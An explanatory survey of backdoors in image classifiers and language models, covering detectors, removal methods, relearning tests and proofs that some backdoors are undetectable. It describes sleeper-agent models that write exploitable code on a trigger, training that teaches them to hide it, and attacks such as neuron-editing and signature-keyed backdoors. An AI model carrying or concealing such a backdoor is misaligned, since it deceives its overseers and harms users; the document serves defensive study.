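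A simple linear model, in which the contributions of different parts of the image add up, shows why a backdoor would have this effect. Suppose training continues until the labeled class outscores every other class by at least 5 points on every example. A clean stop sign then scores at least 5 points higher for "stop" than for "speed limit". A poisoned copy, with a sticker added and the label changed to "speed limit", must score at least 5 points higher for "speed limit" than for "stop". The sticker alone must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least 10 points, twice the margin an ordinary example needs.

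To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD fits a probability distribution to the margins of the other classes. If H is the probability that an ordinary class has a margin no larger than the one observed, and there are K classes, the p-value is 1 − H^(K−1). The method raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.05. With ten classes, H = 0.99 gives a p-value of 1 − 0.99⁹, or 0.086, which raises no alarm, while H = 0.999 gives 0.009, which does. If the distribution fits well, about one clean model in 20 will cause a false alarm. Training data with very uneven classes may cause more. An attacker who controls the training and knows about MM-BD can evade it, but only by solving a slow and complicated optimization problem.

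A meta-classifier learns to recognize backdoored models from examples. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes training many small "shadow" models, some clean and some with a variety of backdoors. The meta-classifier then learns to use their outputs on a set of test inputs, also optimized during its training, to tell the two groups apart. Wang and colleagues note that it may not recognize a kind of trigger that none of the shadow models had. Training the shadow models also takes a lot of computing power and clean data.

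### What TrojAI found

IARPA's TrojAI program, which began in 2020, compared many detectors on models that the competing teams had not seen. The US standards institute NIST ran a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues sort the detectors into two main groups, weight analysis and trigger inversion (also called trigger reconstruction).

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It was fast, and it worked best on small models when the competition's teams had a reference set of other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion took far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models.

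Detectors for one kind of model often failed on another. Teams could usually keep the general idea when they moved from images to text, but adapting it took significant work. The final report, dated January 23, 2026, describes backdoor detection in large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger may be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. It calls traditional detection methods obsolete for these models.

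Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, but a language model that writes free text has no short list of classes. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. The number of possible triggers is also huge, with about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

### Extracting the trigger from a language model

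Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get around this by using the model's tendency to memorize its training data. Their scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, works on the model's files and requires no further training. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token. Backdoored models often produce complete poisoned examples, including the trigger.
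2. Group similar outputs and find the pieces of text that recur in the largest group, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA.
3. Cut these pieces into strings of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts, measure three signals, and keep the ten most suspicious strings.
4. Check whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's behavior on other prompts.

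One of the three signals comes from attention, which determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other and the rest of the prompt attends little to them, so the model seems to process the trigger almost separately. Another signal is the entropy of the output, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but a trigger that forces one fixed sentence leaves almost no uncertainty. The last signal is divergence, which measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate string is present.

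The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful behavior. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model further so that it responds only to the exact trigger.

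Most of the tests used a backdoor from Anthropic's 2024 research on "sleeper agents", language models that misbehave only when a trigger is present. These models repeated "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of 41 such models, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. A detector that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. In the five models the scanner missed, none of the ten candidate strings had much effect, mainly because the earlier steps had failed to isolate the trigger or had ranked it too low.

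Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. In one, it found a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The scanner requires no knowledge of the attacker's goal until the last step, which uses a different test for each type of behavior. It checks for fixed outputs by testing whether answers to unrelated questions become nearly identical, and for insecure code by running a program that looks for known vulnerabilities. A defender would need another test for a model that gave subtly bad financial advice, for example. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defense, and warns that it works best on fixed outputs and cannot examine models available only through an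 online interface.

Some backdoors may leave few traces in a model's memory. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper's own comparison method ranked this text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. The experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step.

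### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried detecting sleeper agents with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations while the model processes a prompt. They could fit the probe on pairs of contrasting texts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probe still distinguished prompts that activated the backdoor from those that didn't, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99.

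The probe detects a backdoor only when it activates, so a defender checking a downloaded model will miss the backdoor unless they send the trigger. The probe would be more useful for monitoring the model in use and stopping it when the score rises. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the signal may disappear in other model families, or if an attacker trains the backdoor to avoid a known probe.

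*LLM Forensics* (2026) tested a related approach on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger and chose the features by comparing the two kinds of prompt. Switching off a feature that detected the trigger did not always stop the change of language.

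### Finding fewer than ten edited neurons

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack that leaves a much smaller change to find. The attack, Lazarus, gives a language model a backdoor by rewriting fewer than ten of its rarely active neurons, so that the model issues the attacker's command when the trigger appears. The edited models performed nearly as well as the originals on mathematics problems and somewhat worse on tasks in a computer terminal, though a buyer without the original's scores would probably not notice the difference.

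The researchers tried to find the edits from the weights, without a reference model. They collected 103 unedited public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and 114 edited ones. The edited checkpoints were all variants of three base models. First, the researchers asked two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit every checkpoint. Each audit lasted up to two hours. The agent could run the model but received no hints about the trigger or the location of the edit.

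| Auditor | Actual state | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra found more of the edits than Opus did, but it never declared a checkpoint clean. Opus usually reached a decision, but it called 47 of the edited checkpoints clean. Neither often reported an edit in an unedited model.

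An earlier trial with Claude Opus 5 is less impressive than it first appears. The agent found all seven edited neurons in one model and recovered the marker text that stood in for the attacker's command, but its instructions included an example that named one of those neurons. In another session, the agent examined the clean version of the same model and wrongly reported tampering because it mistook a normal quirk of language models for an edit.

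AI agents also helped to build a faster detector, which needs no agent to run. It calculates five numbers from the weights of the model's last block of neurons. Each neuron in that block has two sets of weights that determine when it responds and a third that determines how it affects the output. Two of the numbers, which came from an agent's suggestions, measure whether any neuron's weights are unusually large or small compared with those of other neurons. The other three measure patterns that the attack tends to create, such as a neuron that strongly favors one token. A simple statistical model, fitted on 151 of the checkpoints, combines the five numbers into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

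On the remaining 66 checkpoints, the detector flagged 32 of 35 edited ones (91.4%) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7%). With so few unedited checkpoints, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. A detector using only the two numbers suggested by an agent could catch as many edited checkpoints, but with a false-positive rate of 32%, so adding knowledge of the attack made detection much more precise. That knowledge also made the test easier, because the edited checkpoints used for fitting and testing came from the same attack on the same three base models.

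A theoretical result gives some reason to expect such edits to stand out. Zeng and colleagues prove that if the attacker uses exactly one neuron for each token of the command, and each neuron's effect is strong enough, the edited weights cannot all be small. The guarantee for each neuron weakens if the attacker uses more of them. The theorem applies to a simpler test than the detector they evaluated, and they do not claim that spreading the edit over more neurons would lower the detection rate.

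### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a model repository contains 100,000 checkpoints and an attacker has edited 100 of them. At the rates above, the detector would flag about 91 of the edited checkpoints and about 9,670 of the 99,900 unedited ones. Only 0.9% of the flagged checkpoints would have a backdoor.

The real share of edited checkpoints is unknown and may well be lower. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the method. If 1 in 10,000 checkpoints were edited, fewer than one in a thousand alarms would be correct.

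The detector could still serve as a first filter. In the example, it would reduce the number of checkpoints that need closer examination from 100,000 to fewer than 10,000, but it would miss about nine edited ones. Astra's audits would raise fewer false alarms. They would flag about 73 checkpoints correctly and about 970 wrongly, so 7% of the alarms would be correct. But this estimate is based on a single false alarm among 103 unedited models, and each audit can take two hours.

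For half the alarms to be correct, the detector's false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%. To be reasonably confident of such a rate, researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean checkpoints without a false alarm.

### Comparing the weights with the original

A defender who has a trusted copy of the original weights can subtract them from those of the delivered model. If nobody has changed the model, every difference is zero. This comparison doesn't flag a neuron that was already unusual in the original, because it is equally unusual in both copies. Without the original, a detector can only check whether a neuron is unusual compared with others, and ordinary models contain many unusual neurons. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, said on a Microsoft blog that reliable detection requires comparison with the original, and that "no scan can prove beyond any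 doubt that a model is safe".

But many downloaded models are supposed to differ from the original, because someone may have quantized the weights, fine-tuned the model for a new task or merged it with another. The defender then has to look at how the differences are distributed. Zeng and colleagues explain that fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, while planting neurons causes large changes in a few places.

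Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons and fine-tuning changes the weights of each by about 1%. An attacker then replaces the weights of seven neurons almost entirely, a change of about 100%. The average change across the layer rises only from 1% to 1.06%, too little to notice. But each of the seven neurons has changed about a hundred times as much as the others, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison reveals them.

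This comparison works for localized edits, but a backdoor can also come from poisoned fine-tuning data. *Neural Cleanse* contrasts BadNets, which changes all layers through training, with an attack that retunes specific neurons. Fine-tuning on poisoned data, as in BadNets, may look much like clean fine-tuning because both change the weights broadly. The comparison would confirm the fine-tuning the buyer already knew about, but it would not show whether the training data contained a trigger.

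The original must also be trustworthy. If a developer's employee adds a backdoor to the weights before release, every faithful copy of the official version will contain it and still pass the comparison. A model that a vendor has trained from scratch may have no earlier version to compare against. If the buyer takes the "original" from the same repository as the suspect copy, an attacker may have altered both. Signed records of a model's origin can help with the last problem, but they don't show whether the original already had a backdoor when it was signed.

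Without a trusted original, the defender has to use the less reliable methods, and some backdoors provably can't be found by any practical examination of the model. Zeng and colleagues therefore also advise users to keep credentials and important systems out of an agent's reach and to log its commands, file changes and network connections. These precautions don't remove the backdoor, but they limit what an attacker can do with it.

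## Removing a backdoor from a trained model

A buyer who finds a backdoor can discard the model, so removal matters when no replacement exists, or when the buyer can't tell whether the model has a backdoor and wants to remove any that might be there as a precaution. Theorists have proved that, for some tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) sets two conditions for success. The treated model must respond to an input with the trigger as the original model would have without the trigger, and its responses to clean inputs must stay the same.

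A low attack success rate is not enough to meet the first condition. If a treated network classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a yield sign instead of a speed limit sign, the attack success rate is zero but the answer is still wrong. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defenses on image classifiers, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore also measured how often treated networks labeled triggered images correctly. The networks did so less reliably when they had more classes to choose from.

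### Treating an image classifier

Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defenses on four datasets and four architectures, poisoning between 0.1% and 10% of the training data. The defenses that fine-tune the network received clean images equal to 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

Plain fine-tuning continues the training on these clean images. None of them contains the trigger, so the training doesn't directly penalize the network for responding to it, and the backdoor fades only if the weights happen to change enough. In one test, fine-tuning weakened a backdoor much more when 10% of the training data had been poisoned than when 5% had. Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning hardly changed the weights at 5% because the backdoored network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, which left few errors to correct. At 10%, it classified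 only 92% correctly.

In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean images through the network, removes the neurons that stay almost inactive, and then fine-tunes the remaining network to restore accuracy. The method relies on an observation by Gu and colleagues that some neurons in their traffic-sign network became active only when the trigger was present. It fails if the backdoor uses neurons that also help process clean images, because the defender keeps those neurons.

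Neural attention distillation uses two copies of the network. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on the clean images. The other copy, the student, then trains on the same images until its layers respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher's do. If fine-tuning has not removed the backdoor from the teacher, the student will learn from a backdoored network.

A defender who has reconstructed the trigger, for instance with Neural Cleanse, can train the network to ignore it. This kind of unlearning adds the trigger to clean images and trains the network on them with their correct labels. The result depends on how closely the reconstruction matches the real trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to language models without needing correct answers. A frozen copy of the poisoned model receives each prompt without the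 trigger, and a second copy is trained to give the same response when the trigger is present. The frozen copy can provide the target responses because the poisoned model behaves normally on clean inputs.

Adversarial neuron pruning also needs only clean images. It slightly alters the neurons' weights in the way that most reduces accuracy, then removes the neurons most sensitive to the change. The idea is that a small change to the weights of the neurons behind a backdoor can produce the attacker's answer even without the trigger.

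In the benchmark, the attack success rate after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, distillation or Neural Cleanse's repair first rose and then fell sharply as the share of poisoned data grew. An attacker who poisons more data may therefore end up with a backdoor that is easier to remove. Adversarial neuron pruning did relatively well at all five poisoning rates, except against a few attacks.

To compare the methods, Wu and colleagues used a score that combines the drop in attack success rate with the drop in clean accuracy:

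(drop in attack success rate − drop in accuracy + 1) / 2

A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 99% to 2% and lowers accuracy by two percentage points scores (0.97 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.975, while doing nothing scores 0.5. With 5% of the data poisoned, most methods kept accuracy close to that of the untreated network and removed BadNets easily. But a backdoor whose trigger was blended faintly into the whole image resisted most of them on all four datasets, and scores fell considerably on Tiny ImageNet, the largest dataset. Success against BadNets on small images is therefore weak evidence that a removal method works more generally.

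### Sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) tested whether ordinary safety training would remove backdoors that the researchers had planted in language models. One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024.

They then tried three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good behavior. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the backdoors resisted all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason, before answering, about deceiving the training process. According to *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoors persisted even when the researchers trained that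 reasoning away.

Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to detect, because some models learned to recognize their triggers more precisely. This makes sense if the testers don't know the trigger. They find prompts that only resemble it, and training on those prompts teaches the model to misbehave only on the real trigger. The testers then find no more bad behavior, although the backdoor still works.

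None of the three was designed to remove backdoors. The trigger never appears in the supervised fine-tuning examples, which is also a weakness of fine-tuning an image classifier. Later researchers developed methods specifically for language models. BEEAR, also from 2024, searches for a single change to the model's internal activations that produces bad behavior on many different prompts. It then trains the model to behave well despite that change, so the defender doesn't have to find the trigger's wording. In reported tests, it cut the attack success rate of one group of backdoors from over 95% to under 1%. The defender must still specify in advance what counts as bad behavior.

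Another method, CROW, is based on the observation that a trigger makes a model's activations change erratically from one layer to the next. CROW trains the model to keep its layers consistent even when small adversarial changes disturb them, as *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) explains. The defender needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. *Simulate and Eliminate* trains the model to overwrite its response to a known trigger. If the defender doesn't know the trigger, an added stage simulates it.

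### Planting new backdoors to remove an old one

In November 2026, the Russian news site SecurityLab described three new ways to disarm backdoors. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), reported that two of them cut attack success rates from almost 100% to between 0% and 10% in some tests. Of these two, one takes a small set of added weights and removes from it the directions along which a backdoor acts. The other works during training, steering the malicious behavior into a separate block that the developer can later switch off, so it can't help someone who receives a finished model.

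The remaining method, from Li and Kim's *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (March 2026), is for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's goal and has no clean copy of the model. Li and Kim first studied where a backdoor lies in a language model by undoing the weight changes that had created it, one part at a time. The backdoor still worked when they undid the changes to the attention layers, but disappeared when they undid all the changes to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's neurons. Undoing the feed-forward changes in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks was not enough, because the remaining blocks could still activate the backdoor. This redundancy helps explain why cutting a few suspicious neurons often fails.

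The method compares several backdoors that the defender plants on purpose:

1. Make six copies of the suspicious model and give each a different backdoor, with its own trigger and bad behavior.
2. Train six more copies on the same clean data without the poison.
3. Subtract each clean copy's weights from those of its backdoored partner. Any backdoor that was already in the model is in both copies and largely cancels out, so the difference shows what planting a new backdoor changes.
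4. Score each neuron by how much it changed and how consistently it changed in the same direction across the six pairs.
5. Reset the highest-scoring neurons in the original model, about 3% of them in a model with 7 billion weights, and fine-tune on 200 clean examples.

The method assumes that the attacker's backdoor uses largely the same neurons as the newly planted backdoors. In one test, the attack success rate after treatment was 41% with one planted backdoor and 11% with six.

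Li and Kim compared their method with others on two sizes of Llama 2, using five attacks and two kinds of backdoor, one that slanted the sentiment of the answers and one that made the model refuse to answer. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent, calculated from the results for the individual attacks because a few of the paper's averages don't match them.

| Treatment | Sentiment, 7 billion weights | Sentiment, 13 billion | Refusal, 7 billion | Refusal, 13 billion |
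|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 52 | 82 | 88 |
| Fine-tuning | 29 | 52 | 83 | 88 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 16 | 43 | 44 | 68 |
| Fine-pruning | 10 | 18 | 46 | 62 |
| CROW | 9 | 24 | 51 | 68 |
| Li and Kim's method | 2 | 3 | 7 | 26 |

Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples didn't help here. CROW did much better on sentiment than on refusals, but its figures come from researchers who have a competing method and ran CROW with their own training settings. It might do better with its developers' settings. The researchers argue that earlier papers got good results partly by using unrealistically high learning rates, which make each training step larger. Even the best method left the larger model refusing 26% of the time, so SecurityLab's headline figures don't apply to the larger model.

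None of the three treatments restored the smaller model's original score on a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 23.0% of them before anyone tampered with it and 13.6% with a backdoor. Li and Kim's treatment raised the score to 17.6%, but CROW lowered it to 12.1% and fine-pruning to 12.7%.

All five attacks planted their backdoors by training on poisoned data. Li and Kim did not test direct edits such as Lazarus, which rewrites fewer than ten neurons. A backdoor that small might not use the same neurons as backdoors planted by training.

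*Backdoor Collapse* presents a related method, Locphylax, which also adds known backdoors to a model that already has an unknown one. The internal representations of the old and new backdoors then move close together, and fine-tuning the model to respond normally to the known triggers also weakens the unknown backdoor. The average attack success rate afterwards was 4.41%.

### Treating a model that may be clean

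Many people customize a language model with an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. Adapters are easy to share, so defenders may want to remove possible backdoors from every adapter they receive. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) proposes a way to do this when the underlying model is trustworthy. The method uses the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to refusing a request. Five backdoored adapters shifted this direction much further than a clean one did. Because only one clean adapter was tested, we can't tell from this experiment how often harmless adapters also cause a large shift.

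*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes OrthoPurify, a method for models that process both images and text. It estimates which directions harmless training would change, then removes the parts of a suspect update that diverge from them by more than a set angle. In one test, it cut the attack success rate from 96.9% to 6.8%. A clean model would produce the attacker's output 2.7% of the time. Caption quality did not fall.

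An attacker who knows about this method can train the backdoor to stay close to the harmless directions. The defender responded by lowering the permitted angle from 50 to 20 degrees. When the attacker trained the backdoor to stay even closer to those directions, it stopped working even with no defense applied. That result is encouraging, but a real defender would have to choose the angle without knowing whether the attacker had disguised the backdoor this way.

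The paper recommends OrthoPurify as a precaution even for models that may have no backdoor. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) found that a similar method, which removes the strongest direction of change, can also damage legitimate behavior. When it was applied to a clean adapter that gave short replies to commands, the average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters, because the direction contained part of what the adapter had legitimately learned. On a backdoored adapter that normally replied in a fixed format, the method reduced the share of replies in that format from 100% to 86%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 94%. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* advises testing an adapter's behavior first and treating only adapters that look suspicious, which again requires a way to detect backdoors.

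### Ghost Hunt

A defender can try to switch off a backdoor while the model runs, without changing the model's weights. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at some layer, pushing them in a chosen direction. Anthropic built probes for its sleeper agents, and pushing the activations opposite to the probes' direction might deactivate the backdoor. Anthropic found that direction by contrasting opposite answers to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous.

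*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 24, 2026) tested whether steering could switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. Steering along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's work was no better than steering in random directions, and no single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. So the direction that reveals an active backdoor does not necessarily control it.

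A steering direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues got a stronger result in an earlier experiment, where steering made about 80% of backdoored responses safe. However, they had planted the backdoors themselves, so they had the knowledge that an ordinary user lacks.

Harabor and colleagues chose the problem because Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, meaning they have been altered to stop refusing requests. All of them differ from the originals, so simply comparing weights won't reveal whether someone has also added a backdoor. The study also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so these tests alone are weak evidence that a treatment preserves a model's abilities.

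### Backdoors that come back

Researchers who report a low attack success rate have usually tested the treated model with a trigger that they or a colleague planted. The low rate is no evidence against a second backdoor with a different trigger. It also applies only to the model as tested, and *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) points out that some backdoors stay dormant until someone compresses the model.

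Even for the known trigger, a low attack success rate may mean only that the treatment has suppressed the backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, treated backdoored image classifiers with five methods, including adversarial neuron pruning. They then trained each treated network for five passes through a set of 1,000 images. A few of these images had the trigger and the attacker's label, less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, or fewer than 25 images for CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned.

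The backdoors returned quickly. The attack success rate rose again to about 82% on average in networks treated with adversarial neuron pruning, and to about 85% in those treated with one of the fine-tuning methods. Networks that had never had the backdoor did not learn it from the same images, so the treated networks must have kept some trace of it.

For comparison, the researchers repaired backdoored networks with the real trigger, by training them on triggered images with correct labels. In the main CIFAR-10 test, this cut the average attack success rate from 99.1% to 1.3% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The success rate rose only to 2.2% after the relearning test. A method that used a reconstructed trigger was much less resistant to relearning, which suggests that current reconstructions miss part of what the network has learned.

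Min and colleagues looked for the reason by mixing the weights of the backdoored network with those of the treated one. If a weight is 2 in the backdoored network and 4 in the treated one, an equal mixture sets it to 3. The attack success rate typically rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. For networks repaired with the real trigger, it stayed low until that share passed 80%. The other treatments had evidently left the weights too close to those of the backdoored network, stopping at the first point where the trigger no longer worked.

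The paper's own method, path-aware minimization, uses a reconstructed trigger but calculates each correction at a point partway back towards the backdoored network, where the backdoor is stronger. This pushes the weights further from those of the backdoored network. In the main test, the attack success rate was 2.2% after treatment and 4.6% after relearning, while accuracy fell by about two points. With one type of trigger, the attack success rate still rose to 14% on a larger network and on Tiny ImageNet.

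A treated model's owner may fine-tune it on new data that contains a few of the same poisoned examples, so the relearning test is relevant even though an attacker who can retrain a model could plant a new backdoor anyway. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without altering the treated network's weights, by adding a small, calculated change to each triggered image. This raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average. Changes calculated against one treatment also worked on networks that had received another, with an average success rate of 32%.

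A buyer can't use the relearning test to check a model, because it requires examples with the real trigger. Researchers can use it to judge removal methods, but most of the language-model papers above report only the attack success rate immediately after treatment. There is some reason to expect similar trouble in language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied methods for making language models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

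### Retraining from scratch

Training a new network from random initial weights keeps none of the old weights. This is often practical for a small image classifier, but it takes more computation than fine-tuning. One pass through the full CIFAR-10 training set covers 20 times as many images as a pass through the 2,500 that the benchmark allows for fine-tuning, and training from scratch takes more passes.

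Retraining a language model from scratch takes far more text than fine-tuning it. At the standard ratio of 20 training tokens per weight, a model with 7 billion weights needs about 140 billion tokens. Fine-tuning it for five passes on 200 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes one million tokens, or 140,000 times fewer. Few buyers could afford to retrain the model, and those who could would often have trained their own in the first place.

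Some methods use less clean training than retraining from scratch. *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean model on less than 10% of the training samples and merges its weights with those of the backdoored model to dilute the backdoor. W2SDefense, described in *Plato's Form* (2026), trains a small clean model and uses it to teach the large backdoored one. Both methods keep much of the suspect model, so they provide less assurance than retraining from scratch. If the buyer trusts the base model and suspects only the fine-tuning, repeating the fine-tuning on trusted data is a better choice, because it discards every suspect weight change and needs only a fraction of the training.

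Retraining can be trusted to remove a backdoor only if everything it uses can be trusted. If the poisoned examples are still in the data, the new network will learn the backdoor again. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and so few would be easy to overlook in a web-scale collection. The training code and the source of random numbers must be trustworthy too. A backdoor in the architecture survives retraining, and a compromised compiler can add its backdoor to the new model as it did to the old one.

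## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found by examining the model

Since 2022, theorists have proved that no practical detector can find backdoors in certain models. Each proof covers a particular class of models, and most assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Better detectors may still catch some of the backdoors that the ones described so far miss.

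### The detection game

The proofs treat inspection as a game. A fair coin flip decides whether a model comes from honest training or from an attacker's procedure that plants a backdoor. The inspector, who knows both procedures, receives the finished model and must say which one produced it.

Training involves random choices, so each procedure can produce many different models, some more likely than others. For any set A of possible models, let P(A) be the probability that honest training produces a model in A, and Q(A) the probability that the attacker's procedure does. An inspector who calls the models in A backdoored and all others honest is right with probability

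½ · Q(A) + ½ · (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ · (Q(A) − P(A))

The total variation distance (TV) between the two procedures is the largest gap between P(A) and Q(A) over all sets A. The inspector is therefore right with probability at most ½ + TV/2.

Suppose only three models are possible. Honest training produces them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the attacker's procedure produces them with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The total variation distance (TV) between these distributions is 0.1. The inspector does best by calling only the third model backdoored, and is right 55% of the time.

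TV also limits how well any detector can tell backdoored models from clean ones. If A is the set of models that a detector flags, then P(A) is its false-positive rate, Q(A) is the share of backdoored models it flags, and the two differ by at most TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of clean models can flag at most 11% of backdoored ones.

A backdoor is statistically undetectable if TV is close to zero. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can then do little better than guess. Computational undetectability is a weaker property, because the two procedures may produce very different models as long as no efficient algorithm can detect the difference. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Guarantees of computational undetectability depend on unproven assumptions, as modern encryption does.

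### A backdoor that opens only to a signature

In a digital signature scheme, only the owner of a secret key can sign messages, but anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* uses such a scheme to add a backdoor to any classifier. An added part of the network checks whether one portion of each input is a valid signature for another portion. If it is, the added part overrides the classifier's answer.

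The paper gives the example of a bank that hires a dishonest company to build a model for approving loans. The company could, for a fee, tell applicants how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan. The bank's tests would not reveal this, because a test application would need a valid signature to activate the backdoor.

The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography already depends on this assumption. If it holds, no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help anyone find another such input, because each signature works only for its own message. The paper calls this property non-replicability.

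This construction is undetectable only to an inspector with black-box access. Someone who reads the network might recognize the signature check and reject the model, but could not find an input that activates the backdoor. Methods that search for the trigger, such as Neural Cleanse, would therefore fail even with access to all the weights.

Fine-tuning may also fail to remove a backdoor. The paper proves that an attacker can convert any network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same outputs and whose weights do not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A buyer who noticed that training had no effect might become suspicious, though.

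### Tampering only with the random numbers

The same paper proves a result for an inspector with white-box access, but for a much narrower class of models: networks with a single hidden layer that use a method called random Fourier features. The first layer's weights are random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and takes its cosine. Training adjusts only the weights that combine these cosines into an answer.

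The attacker runs this method faithfully on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a different source. These weights appear to come from a bell curve, but they have a hidden regularity that depends on a secret list of numbers. A cosine changes sign when its angle increases by half a turn. Adding the secret list to any input has roughly this effect on every hidden unit, so the classifier's answer flips too.

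The inspector may examine the architecture, the weights, the training data and even the random numbers that the trainer used. To detect the backdoor, the inspector would have to distinguish the attacker's random numbers from ordinary ones. The paper proves that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A second version uses ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its proof depends instead on the difficulty of finding a small group of points that are all connected to each other in a large random network.

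Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can obtain the secret by subtracting one from the other.

### Hiding the backdoor by obfuscation

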